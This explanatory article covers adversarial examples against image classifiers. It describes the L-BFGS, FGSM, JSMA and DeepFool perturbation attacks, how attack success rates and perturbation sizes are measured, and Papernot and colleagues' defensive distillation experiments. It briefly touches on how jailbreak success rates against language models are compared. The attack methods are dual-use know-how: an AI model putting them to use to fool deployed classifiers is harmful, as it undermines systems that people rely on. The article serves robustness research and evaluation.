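# Attack success rates of minimal-perturbation adversarial examples and the failure of defensive distillation

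## Adversarial examples, distances and the softmax layer

Defensive distillation is a way of training image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong label. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, where it reduced the success rate of their attack on a network for handwritten digits from over 95% to under 1%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built new attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on networks with the same defence.

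Both measurements can be right. A low success rate may come from a model that resists small changes to its input or from a weak attack. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how a classifier turns an image into a label and how the attacks use that process.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Its input is a row of numbers, usually the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three.

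Most of the work on defensive distillation uses two collections of small labelled images. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers (three per pixel). Each collection has 10,000 images for testing and the rest for training.

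The classifiers here are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic layers with many adjustable numbers, the parameters, which training sets. Near the end of the chain the network computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, written z₁ to z_N for N classes, and they can be any size, positive or negative. A final layer, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

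F(x)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here x is the image, F(x)ᵢ is the probability of class i, and T is a positive number called the temperature. In ordinary use T is 1. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability.

For three classes with logits 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, so the network appears almost certain of the first class. The same logits give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 10, and 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at T = 100. As T grows, each probability approaches 1/N.

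The first class has the highest probability at each of these temperatures. In general, dividing all the logits by the same positive number T never changes the predicted label or the ranking of the other classes. If zᵢ is larger than zⱼ, then zᵢ/T is larger than zⱼ/T. The exponential function preserves that order, and so does the final division, which uses the same denominator for every class. Changing T does change the probabilities, often greatly, along with anything computed from them.

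The cross-entropy loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the desired ones. If Yᵢ is the desired probability of class i and F(x)ᵢ is the network's probability, the loss is −Σᵢ Yᵢ log F(x)ᵢ. With an ordinary label, Y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

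Training lowers this loss with the help of its gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. An attacker can run the same calculation with the roles reversed, holding the parameters fixed and differentiating with respect to the pixels. The result is the input gradient, written ∇ₓ loss. For an MNIST image it consists of 784 numbers, each the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel brightens. The chain rule splits it into two parts:

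∇ₓ loss = (1/T) Σᵢ (F(x)ᵢ − Yᵢ) ∇ₓ zᵢ

The term ∇ₓ zᵢ describes how the logits change with the pixels, and the factor in front of it depends only on the probabilities and the temperature. All four early attacks described below start from gradients of this kind, but they take the gradient of different outputs.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker

People were fooling learned classifiers well before deep networks became common. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the published work back to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) later introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, along with an interest in making the change as small as possible. They reported that for every network and every sample they tested, they could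 find an altered image that the network misclassified, even though it was hard to tell from the original.

They compared tailored changes with random noise on MNIST. Tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable. Adversarial examples thus lie close to ordinary images, but in directions that random sampling rarely hits, so a poor search can easily miss them.

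A claim about an attack needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label, such as a 7 for an image of a 3, needs a targeted attack, while one who will accept any wrong label needs only an untargeted attack. Targeted attacks are harder. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker who can carry them out can also produce an untargeted attack by trying each wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original image. With ten classes, this takes nine runs per image.

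Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute any gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs, or else must attack a substitute model and hope that the results carry over. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes more levels, from an attacker who has both the network and its training data down to one who has only a fixed collection of past inputs and outputs. Between these is the "oracle" attacker, who can choose inputs and observe the outputs. This attacker's capabilities also depend on how many queries they can make and whether the model returns probabilities or only a label.

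Carlini and Wagner defend the assumption of white-box access as both conservative and realistic. Few companies release their models' parameters, but an attacker with query access can train a substitute model and transfer attacks from it. White-box access is also the right assumption for testing a defence, because an evaluator wants to find any nearby adversarial examples by any means available. Serban and colleagues caution, however, that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may bear little resemblance to any real one.

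The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x without altering the training process. Every pixel of x + δ must stay in the valid range, but the main constraint is that δ must be small. Without this constraint the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7.

### Three ways to measure a change

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example partly by its resemblance to a valid input in the eyes of a human. No algorithm can consult a human at every step, so the attacks substitute a distance between the two lists of pixel values. Three distances dominate the literature, and all belong to one family, the Lp norms:

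‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p = 2 gives the L2 distance, the Euclidean length of the change. As p grows without limit, the largest entry dominates and the formula approaches the L∞ distance, the largest change to any single value. The L0 distance, which fits the formula only loosely despite its name, counts the entries that differ.

The perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) changes two pixels of a four-pixel image, so L0 = 2. The squares of the changes, 0.09 and 0.16, add up to 0.25, and the square root gives L2 = 0.5. The largest change, ignoring sign, is 0.4, so L∞ = 0.4.

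L0, L2 and L∞ can rank the same two changes to an image differently. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 under all three. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of size 784 under L0 and 2.8 under L2, but only 0.1 under L∞. A model that withstands every small L∞ change may still misclassify an image after an attack completely changes a few pixels, so a robustness figure means little without the distance it refers to. For colour images, L0 also depends on what is counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three colour values change, while some earlier work counted each value separately.

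None of the three distances perfectly measures what people see. Shifting a digit one pixel to the left doesn't change which digit people see, but all three distances are large because many pixels along the edges of the strokes change, some from black to white. For L0, some direct evidence comes from Papernot and colleagues, who showed altered MNIST digits to 184 people online. People named the right digit 95% of the time for unaltered images, 90% when the attack had changed no more than about 14% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. They also did better when the changed pixels differed from their original values by at most 0.7 than when they differed by the full 1, which L0 does not measure. Papernot and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and they cover only simple black-and-white digits.

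Carlini and Wagner use all three distances but decline to say which is best. Serban and colleagues still listed the choice as an open question in 2020. They mention one alternative, the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much brightness has to move and how far, so a small shift counts as a small change.

### The attacks available by early 2016

Ideally, an attack would find the minimal perturbation, the smallest δ under the chosen distance that changes the label as required. No formula gives this δ for a neural network, because the label depends on the pixels in a highly irregular way. Attacks therefore approximate it, and the size of the perturbation they find is only an upper bound on the minimum, since a smaller one may exist. Four attacks were in use when Carlini and Wagner began their work.

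**L-BFGS.** Szegedy and colleagues built the first of them, a targeted attack for the L2 distance, and it takes its name from the general-purpose minimisation routine at its core. Requiring the label to equal the target t exactly is awkward for such a routine, because a label jumps from one class to another and gives no hint of being close. They therefore replaced the requirement with a penalty. In Carlini and Wagner's notation, the attack looks for the image x′ that minimises

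c · ‖x′ − x‖₂² + loss(x′, t)

while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The first term favours images close to the original and the second favours images that the network assigns to t. The constant c sets the exchange rate between them. If c is too large the search hardly moves and the label stays put, and if it is too small the attack succeeds with a needlessly large change, so the method repeats the minimisation for many values of c and keeps the closest success. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss this would give the exact answer. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and the repeated minimisation is also slow, taking more than four seconds for a single MNIST image in one 2015 comparison.

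**FGSM.** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wanted a much faster method, and derived the fast gradient sign method from the fact that many small changes can add up to a large one. If a score is linear in n pixels, with weights of average size m, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε·m·n. The L∞ size of the change is ε however many pixels there are. With 784 pixels, weights averaging 0.1 in size and a shift of 0.1, the score rises by 7.8. If the score were the difference between the top two logits in the earlier example, that would be enough to overturn their gap of 5.

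A deep network is not linear, but FGSM treats its loss as linear in the neighbourhood of x, so that the input gradient takes the place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Here y is the correct label, and the step raises the loss on it, so the attack is untargeted. A targeted version subtracts a step computed from the loss on the target label. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε, which suits the L∞ distance. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. People can still read the digits after a shift this large because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink.

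FGSM is designed for speed and needs only one gradient calculation. The attacker fixes ε beforehand and takes a single step, which may or may not change the predicted class. The method does not search for the smallest perturbation that would change it. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the step is provably the most damaging one of its size, but for a deep network the gradient at x may not accurately predict the loss at a distance of ε.

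**JSMA.** The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Papernot and colleagues, is a targeted L0 attack that changes a few pixels as much as possible. It first computes the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class output changes with each pixel. For a pair of pixels p and q, let α be the combined effect of brightening both on the target class, and β their combined effect on the total of all the other classes. The attack considers only pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, which raise the target's output and lower the others' total, and picks the pair with the largest −α·β. It sets both pixels to full brightness, recomputes the table, and repeats until the network gives the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a preset limit.

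The attack uses pairs because few single pixels pass both tests. In the original paper's example, one pixel has an effect of 5 on the target and 0.1 on the other classes, and a second has −0.5 and −6. The first fails because the other classes also gain slightly, and the second because the target loses. Together they give α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair passes easily. Using pairs means searching some 307,000 of them at the first step on an MNIST image, and larger groups would require far more computation. The search is also greedy: it takes the best pair at each step and never reconsiders, so a smaller set of pixels may exist. On undefended MNIST networks, the attack reached the target label in 97% of attempts and changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average when it succeeded. The original implementation took the derivatives at the logits, because the softmax produced extreme values that made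 the saliency map less accurate.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates the minimal L2 perturbation for untargeted attacks. It starts with linear classifiers, for which the minimal perturbation can be computed exactly. If a classifier separates two classes by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest path from x to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary and has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. With more than two classes, the attack compares the distances to the boundaries and moves towards the nearest one.

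A neural network's decision boundaries are curved. DeepFool replaces each class output with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries, and repeats the approximation there. It stops when the label changes, usually within a few steps, and then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. The method is also greedy, and it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change that alters the label.

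The DeepFool paper did show that its attack finds smaller perturbations than earlier attacks. On one MNIST network, the average change DeepFool needed was 20% of the length of the image, against 25% for L-BFGS, and it took about a tenth of a second per image. FGSM took a fifth of that time but needed a change as long as the image. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool because it uses the L2 distance, which FGSM was not designed for. But according to a footnote in the paper, FGSM could not fool the network on every image in some datasets even with a very large ε, so its failure on an image did not show that the image was safe. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that imprecise attacks can lead to misleading conclusions about robustness, and published the warning in the same month that defensive distillation appeared.

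## How attack success rate and perturbation size are measured

Robustness tests follow two designs, which produce different kinds of measurements. Some tests fix the size of the perturbation in advance, as FGSM does, and others search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's classification, as DeepFool does.

### Fixed budgets and minimal perturbations

In a fixed-budget test, the evaluator chooses a distance metric and a perturbation budget ε, then runs an attack on a set of images. An attempt succeeds if the attack finds an adversarial example within ε of the original image. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

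In a minimal-perturbation test, the attack searches for the smallest change to each image x that produces the wrong label, with no preset limit on its size. The evaluator records d(x), the size of the smallest change found, and uses the mean or median of these sizes as a measure of robustness.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for each design. The fixed-budget formula averages, over the inputs, the highest loss that any permitted change can cause. Counting errors instead of loss gives the success rate of a perfect untargeted attack. The minimal-perturbation formula averages the distance from each input to its nearest adversarial example. In practice, evaluators estimate both quantities with attacks.

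The list of distances from a minimal-perturbation test contains more information than one success rate, because it gives the success rate at every budget:

ASR(ε) = (number of attempts with d(x) ≤ ε) / (number of all attempts)

If the attack finds no adversarial example for an image, that attempt has no distance and counts as a failure at every ε. The evaluator draws the curve of attack success rate against ε by sorting the distances and counting how many are at or below each ε. A fixed-budget attack requires a new run for each point on the curve, although a binary search on the budget for each image reduces the work.

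Papers on defences often report robust accuracy instead. This is the share of all test images that the model still labels correctly when an untargeted attacker may change them by up to ε. An image drops out of this share either because the model already got it wrong or because the attack succeeded on it. If the ASR covers only images that the model classifies correctly without an attack, then

robust accuracy at ε = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR(ε))

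where clean accuracy is the ordinary accuracy on unaltered images. Take a model that is right on 8,000 of 10,000 test images. An attack with an ASR of 40% at some budget succeeds on 3,200 of them, which leaves 4,800 and a robust accuracy of 48%. An evaluator who counts all 10,000 images, and treats the 2,000 errors as successes at distance zero, gets an ASR of 52% from the same run. The formula does not carry over to targeted attacks. An attack that cannot turn a 3 into a 7 within the budget may still be able to turn it into an 8.

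### Two attacks on ten images

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and an evaluator runs two untargeted minimal-perturbation attacks on each of them. The attacks find adversarial examples at these L2 distances, where a dash marks a failure:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
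| Attack B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Attack A has an ASR of 100%, a mean distance of 0.90 and a median of 0.7. Attack B has an ASR of 40% and a mean distance over its successes of 0.45. On each of the four images where both succeeded, A found the smaller change, with a mean of 0.35 against B's 0.45. A's overall mean is higher only because it includes six harder images on which B failed.

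Success rates at a common budget rank the attacks correctly. At a budget of 0.5, A succeeds on 40% of the images and B on 30%, because B's fourth example has a perturbation larger than 0.5. At a budget of 1.0, the rates are 70% and 40%. B's rate stays at 40% for all budgets above 0.6. The median also ranks the attacks correctly if failures count as larger than any success. A's median remains 0.7, while B has no finite median because it failed on more than half the images.

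Carlini and Wagner reported real measurements with the same pattern. They tried several versions of their L2 attack on MNIST and averaged the distances over successes only. Against the hardest target for each image, a version using the softmax probabilities had a mean distance of 2.93 and succeeded on 18% of the images. A version using the logits had a mean distance of 6.03 and succeeded on all of them.

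The probability version's mean perturbation also fell, from 4.55 for the easiest targets to 2.93 for the hardest, while its success rate fell from 80% to 18%. An image cannot need a smaller change for its hardest target than for its easiest, so the mean must have fallen because it excludes the difficult images on which the attack failed. Carlini and Wagner report the success rate beside every mean, so readers can spot the problem.

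### Choices that change the number

An attack's success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Papernot and colleagues tried all nine wrong labels for each of 100 images and counted each of the 900 image-target pairs as an attempt. If an attack reached exactly one wrong label for each image, its success rate would be 11% counted over pairs and 100% counted over images. Pairs that share an image are also likely to succeed or fail together, so 900 pairs from 100 images give a less precise estimate of the success rate on the test set than 900 separate images would.

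Researchers must also choose whether to include images that the model misclassifies without any attack. Carlini and Wagner used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a collection of larger pictures in 1,000 classes, they used only images that the network classified correctly, because its ordinary errors would have inflated the success rate of attacks that aim for the easiest wrong label. They point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, 20% of the images get a wrong label without any change.

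For targeted attacks, the choice of target can matter more than anything else. Carlini and Wagner used three rules:

- **Average case:** pick one wrong label at random for each image.
- **Best case:** attack every wrong label and report the one that was easiest to reach.
- **Worst case:** attack every wrong label and report the one that was hardest to reach.

"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. With ten classes, an attack succeeds in the best case if it reaches any of the nine incorrect labels, and in the worst case only if it reaches all nine. The best case is therefore close to an untargeted attack.

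On their undefended MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner ran a targeted version of FGSM and searched for the smallest ε that worked, however large. It succeeded on 100% of the images in the best case, 42% in the average case and 0% in the worst case. Probability alone predicts a similar spread. If each of nine targets succeeded independently with a chance of 0.42, at least one would succeed (the best case) for 99.3% of images and all nine (the worst case) for 0.04%. Researchers could therefore report the same attack on the same network as always successful or never successful, depending on which case they used. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 of the 1,000 labels to save time, so their search may have missed easier and harder targets there.

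Evaluators who report a mean distance must also decide how to count failures. They can leave them out, as in the mean for attack B, or enter each one at the largest change the attack was allowed to make. In the example, entering failures at a limit of 1.0 would give means of 0.68 for A and 0.78 for B. A limit of 2.5 would give 0.90 and 1.68. Including failures puts the two attacks in the right order, but the size of the gap depends on the limit.

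Papernot and colleagues defined robustness as the average minimal perturbation and estimated it by the number of pixels their attack changed. They did not state how their average accounts for searches that reached the attack's 112-pixel limit. Their highest average for a distilled MNIST network was 14.08% of 784 pixels, or about 110 pixels, so it may reflect the limit more than the network's robustness.

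Rounding matters when the changes are very small. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the possible values are about 0.004 apart. Attacks that search over continuous values can return brightness values that these files can't store. Rounding then erases any change smaller than half a step and may restore the correct label.

FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves each pixel value by about 25 steps, so rounding rarely affects it. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L∞ attack on ImageNet needed an average change of 0.004, or about one step. They therefore rounded every result before counting it as a success. When rounding weakened an example, they could repair it by searching over changes to one pixel value at a time.

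Success also depends on how many steps the attack runs and how many starting points it tries. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. For an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they found that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite a case that took a million. Starting from a random point near the image can reduce the perturbation needed by about 10%, and they report that ten or more starting points work well. They advise against making a small number of steps part of the threat model, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

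An evaluator who uses several attacks or starting points should keep the smallest successful change found for each image. Two attacks that each succeed on half the images could together succeed on anywhere from half to all of them, so their combined success rate cannot be calculated from their separate rates.

L2 and L∞ distances depend on the scale of the pixel values, but L0 does not. A change of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1 is a change of 25.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. Papernot and colleagues rescaled their CIFAR-10 images so that the test values ran from −2.22 to 2.62. If they used one linear scale for all values, the same change would be about 0.48 on their scale. Carlini and Wagner give all their distances on the scale from 0 to 1, but still warn against comparing them directly across datasets. Their ImageNet images have 114 times as many pixels as MNIST images, so an attack that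 changes ten times as many pixels on ImageNet changes a much smaller fraction of the image.

### What a failed attack proves

When an attack produces an adversarial example, anyone can run the model on it and check the label and the distance. If the distance is 0.6, the true minimal perturbation is at most 0.6, although it could be 0.1. When an attack finds nothing within a budget of 0.5, there may be no adversarial example within 0.5, or the attack may have missed it. Writing d*(x) for the true minimal perturbation, the results of any attack satisfy

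d(x) ≥ d*(x) and measured ASR(ε) ≤ true ASR(ε)

where the true ASR is the success rate of an attack that never misses an example. The measured success rate is thus a lower bound on the true one. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, and a better attack can lower it but never raise it.

FGSM's worst-case result on MNIST shows how loose these bounds can be. FGSM did not reach the hardest target for any image at any ε, but on the same network, Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack reached it for every image, with an average change of 0.23. A researcher who had only FGSM could have concluded that no attacker can reach these targets.

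Repeating a weak search many times does not prove that a system never fails. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the tester will almost always be unable to tell this system from one that never fails. Because an attacker does not pick inputs at random, Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to try as hard as they can to break their own defences.

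An untargeted attack can always succeed if the size of the change is unlimited, so a failure under that condition is a fault in the attack. If an attack's success rate levels off below 100% as the budget grows, as attack B's does, the attack has missed adversarial examples that must exist. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the curve of success rate against budget until it reaches 100%. They add that for an attack without a budget, the useful result is the distance, since the success rate should always be 100%.

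The bounds can also reduce the computation needed to compare a new defence with an established one that has already faced a long series of attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attack the new defence with a third of the computation and plot its robust accuracy against ε. They reject it if this curve is already below the established defence's curve, since further attacks can only lower the new defence's curve.

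This shows that the new defence will score worse than the established one did in the full test, but not that it is less robust, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound and might fall further under a stronger attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks all rely on gradients and do not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an image, and such proofs are much harder to obtain for large networks.

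### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when a difference between two success rates supports a conclusion about which system is safer or which attack is better. Their examples come from attacks on language models, but their argument applies to measurement in general. They treat a measured ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. That probability depends on the inputs, on what the attacker may do and on what counts as success. They then give two conditions which together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison:

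- **Conceptual coherence:** the two underlying probabilities must themselves be worth comparing for the claim in question.
- **Measurement validity:** each measured rate must be a valid estimate of its own underlying probability.

They compare a failure of coherence to a medical study that sets two-year survival under a new treatment against three-year survival under the old one, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix. They found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks with success rates of 89% and 31%. The test behind the 31% figure allowed one response to each request, while the test behind the 89% figure generated 392 and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge to assess. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 succeeds, so the extra attempts could account for much of the difference.

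Success rates for two attacks on an image classifier aren't comparable if one is measured on the easiest of nine target classes and the other on a random target, or if one attack gets ten starting points and the other gets one. Extra attempts are good practice for finding a model's weaknesses, but a comparison should give both attacks the same number.

The budget and distance measure must also match, but even then a comparison at one budget may not hold at another. Göpfert and Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, therefore proposed replacing single figures with curves. The practice spread slowly. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counted 22 papers on robustness at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, of which 12 gave results for only one budget.

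Scionis and colleagues later ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 of the models moved by at least five places as the budget changed. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, a model trained with only L∞ changes had a robust accuracy of 71%, compared with 59% for a model trained with a combination of L1, L2 and L∞ changes. (L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.) At larger budgets the order reversed. The rankings also depended on the distance measure, and the model that ranked first under L∞ fell into the bottom half under L0, L1 and L2.

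Measurement validity can fail even when both tests follow the same rules. With language models, some judge, often another model, must decide whether a response counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true probability of success, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of real failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, two systems both have α = 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it makes different kinds of errors on the two. The expected success rates are 60% and 46%, although the systems are equally vulnerable. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

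*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight ways of judging the same outputs and finds that the choice of judge and cutoff can change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model appears more robust. The experiments cover only two models and two attacks.

Attacks on image classifiers largely avoid errors by the judge, because a program can check the label and the distance exactly. But the same formula also describes what happens when an attack misses adversarial examples. Let α be the share of images that have an adversarial example within the budget. If the evaluator checks every reported success, there are no false positives, and the second term disappears:

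measured ASR = s × α

Here s is the share of vulnerable images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Two models' attack success rates are comparable only if s is similar for both, and running the same attack with the same settings does not guarantee this.

Papernot and colleagues used the same distance, choice of targets and pixel limit for networks with and without distillation, so their comparison largely meets the coherence condition. Their success rate on MNIST fell from over 95% to under 1%. Distillation could have caused this by making α very small, or by reducing s to about 1% while α stayed above 95%. The two success rates alone are not enough to tell which happened.

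## What the defence's authors tested and found

Defensive distillation adapts a technique for making networks smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large network, or of a group of networks, so that it could do the same task with less computation.

The technique uses the probabilities that the large network gives to the wrong classes. For one handwritten 2, the network may give a probability of one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7, and for another 2 the reverse. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are too small to affect the cross-entropy loss much. Hinton and colleagues raised the softmax temperature of the trained large network until its probabilities were flat enough for the small ones to affect the loss. They trained the small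 network to match these probabilities at the same temperature, then used it at a temperature of 1.

On MNIST, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at T = 20. In another run, the smaller network trained on no images of 3s, so it could learn about them only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. After a single parameter for that class was adjusted, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

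### The procedure

Papernot and colleagues wanted resistance to attack, so they kept the second network the same size as the first. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with its softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run this network on its own training images, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the same images at temperature T, with the soft labels in place of the ordinary ones.
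4. Set the temperature of the second network, the distilled network, to 1 and use it as the classifier.

The method adds a second round of training but leaves the finished classifier's architecture and running time unchanged, as the authors required of a practical defence.

Defensive distillation also differs from Hinton and colleagues' method because it trains the first network at temperature T from the start, whereas they raised the temperature on a large network they had already trained. The first network in defensive distillation can learn larger logits to compensate, so its soft labels may be less soft than the value of T suggests.

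### The theoretical case

Papernot and colleagues argue that ordinary labels make networks overconfident. With these labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's probability approaches 1, so training pushes the network towards certainty on all images, even ambiguous ones. Their example is a badly written 7 that looks like a 1. A first network might give it a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.

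When the second network is trained on a label of 0.6 and 0.4, it has a higher loss if it is too certain. Its loss is 0.67 if it answers 0.6 and 0.4, but 1.85 if it answers 0.99 and 0.01. The authors expect a network trained this way to fit individual images less tightly and to classify nearby images more consistently.

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" acknowledges that the distilled network should in theory converge to the first network, because the loss on soft labels is lowest when the distilled network reproduces the first network's probabilities exactly. Perfect training would therefore make the distilled network no more robust than the first. The paper argues that real training only approximates this minimum, and it reports that the distilled network behaved better under attack in experiments. It does not explain why the approximation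 errors should favour robustness.

A separate argument concerns the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each class probability changes with each pixel. Papernot and colleagues differentiate the softmax at temperature T and obtain a formula equivalent to

∂F(x)ᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · F(x)ᵢ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − Σₗ F(x)ₗ ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

They conclude that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every entry of the Jacobian smaller. The factor 1/T shrinks the entries in proportion, and dividing the logits by T inside the exponentials shrinks them further. Small changes to the pixels would then cause only small changes in the probabilities, so an attacker would need larger perturbations.

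This conclusion is right at high temperatures, where the probabilities are already close to 1/N, but not at every temperature. In the earlier example with logits 10, 5 and 0, a pixel that raises the first logit at a rate of 1 without affecting the others raises the probability of the first class at a rate of 0.0067 at T = 1, 0.025 at T = 10 and 0.0023 at T = 100. The sensitivity almost quadruples between T = 1 and T = 10 because at T = 1 the probability of the first class is so close to 1 that a small change in a logit hardly moves it.

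The larger gap in the argument is that the distilled network runs at T = 1, where the factor 1/T provides no reduction. Papernot and colleagues respond with the intuition that training at a high temperature encodes the lower sensitivity in the network's parameters, which stay the same when the temperature drops. Lowering the temperature would then make the probabilities more extreme without changing their order. They add that "further formal analysis is needed" and leave it to future work.

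They also appeal to a theorem from learning theory that a training method generalises to new data if it nearly minimises the training loss and is stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the result. They argue that at a suitable temperature, replacing one example hardly changes the soft labels, so distillation is stable. They concede that they have not strictly proved that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one. The theorem also applies to new data from the same source as the training data, and they say that adversarial examples need not come from that source.

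### The main experiment

The case for the defence therefore depended on experiments. Papernot and colleagues used a nine-layer network for each image collection. Without distillation, the MNIST network was 99.51% accurate and the CIFAR-10 network 80.95%. They attacked each network with the 900 JSMA attempts described earlier, using images drawn at random from the test set.

An attempt failed if JSMA had changed 112 values without reaching the target. On MNIST this cap is 14.29% of the 784 pixels. Above that level, people had become much worse at identifying the altered digits. Papernot and colleagues had found that a higher cap did not significantly raise the success rate when they first tested JSMA, on an undefended network. A higher cap could make more difference on a network where the attack needs to change more pixels.

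The same cap of 112 changes was much tighter on CIFAR-10. JSMA counts each of a pixel's three colour values separately, so the cap allowed changes to only 3.6% of an image's 3,072 values. The experiments on human perception had covered only digits, so they were no basis for setting this limit on colour photographs.

The attack also differed from the original JSMA in a way the paper does not make explicit. The defence's authors told Carlini and Wagner that they had taken the derivatives at the softmax output, not at the logits, when they attacked distilled networks. This choice alone does not explain the result, since Carlini and Wagner found that the logit version also fails on distilled networks.

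Papernot and colleagues measured these success rates:

| Training | ASR on MNIST (%) | ASR on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| T = 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| T = 2 | 82.23 | 87.67 |
| T = 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| T = 10 | 6.78 | 47.56 |
| T = 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| T = 30 | 1.44 | 13.23 |
| T = 40 | 0.45 | 9.34 |
| T = 50 | 1.45 | 6.23 |
| T = 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

At T = 100, JSMA reached its target in about 4 of 900 attempts on MNIST, compared with 863 on the undefended network. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 46 times, compared with 791. The small rises and falls on MNIST above T = 20 mean little, because the number of successes only varied between 4 and 13.

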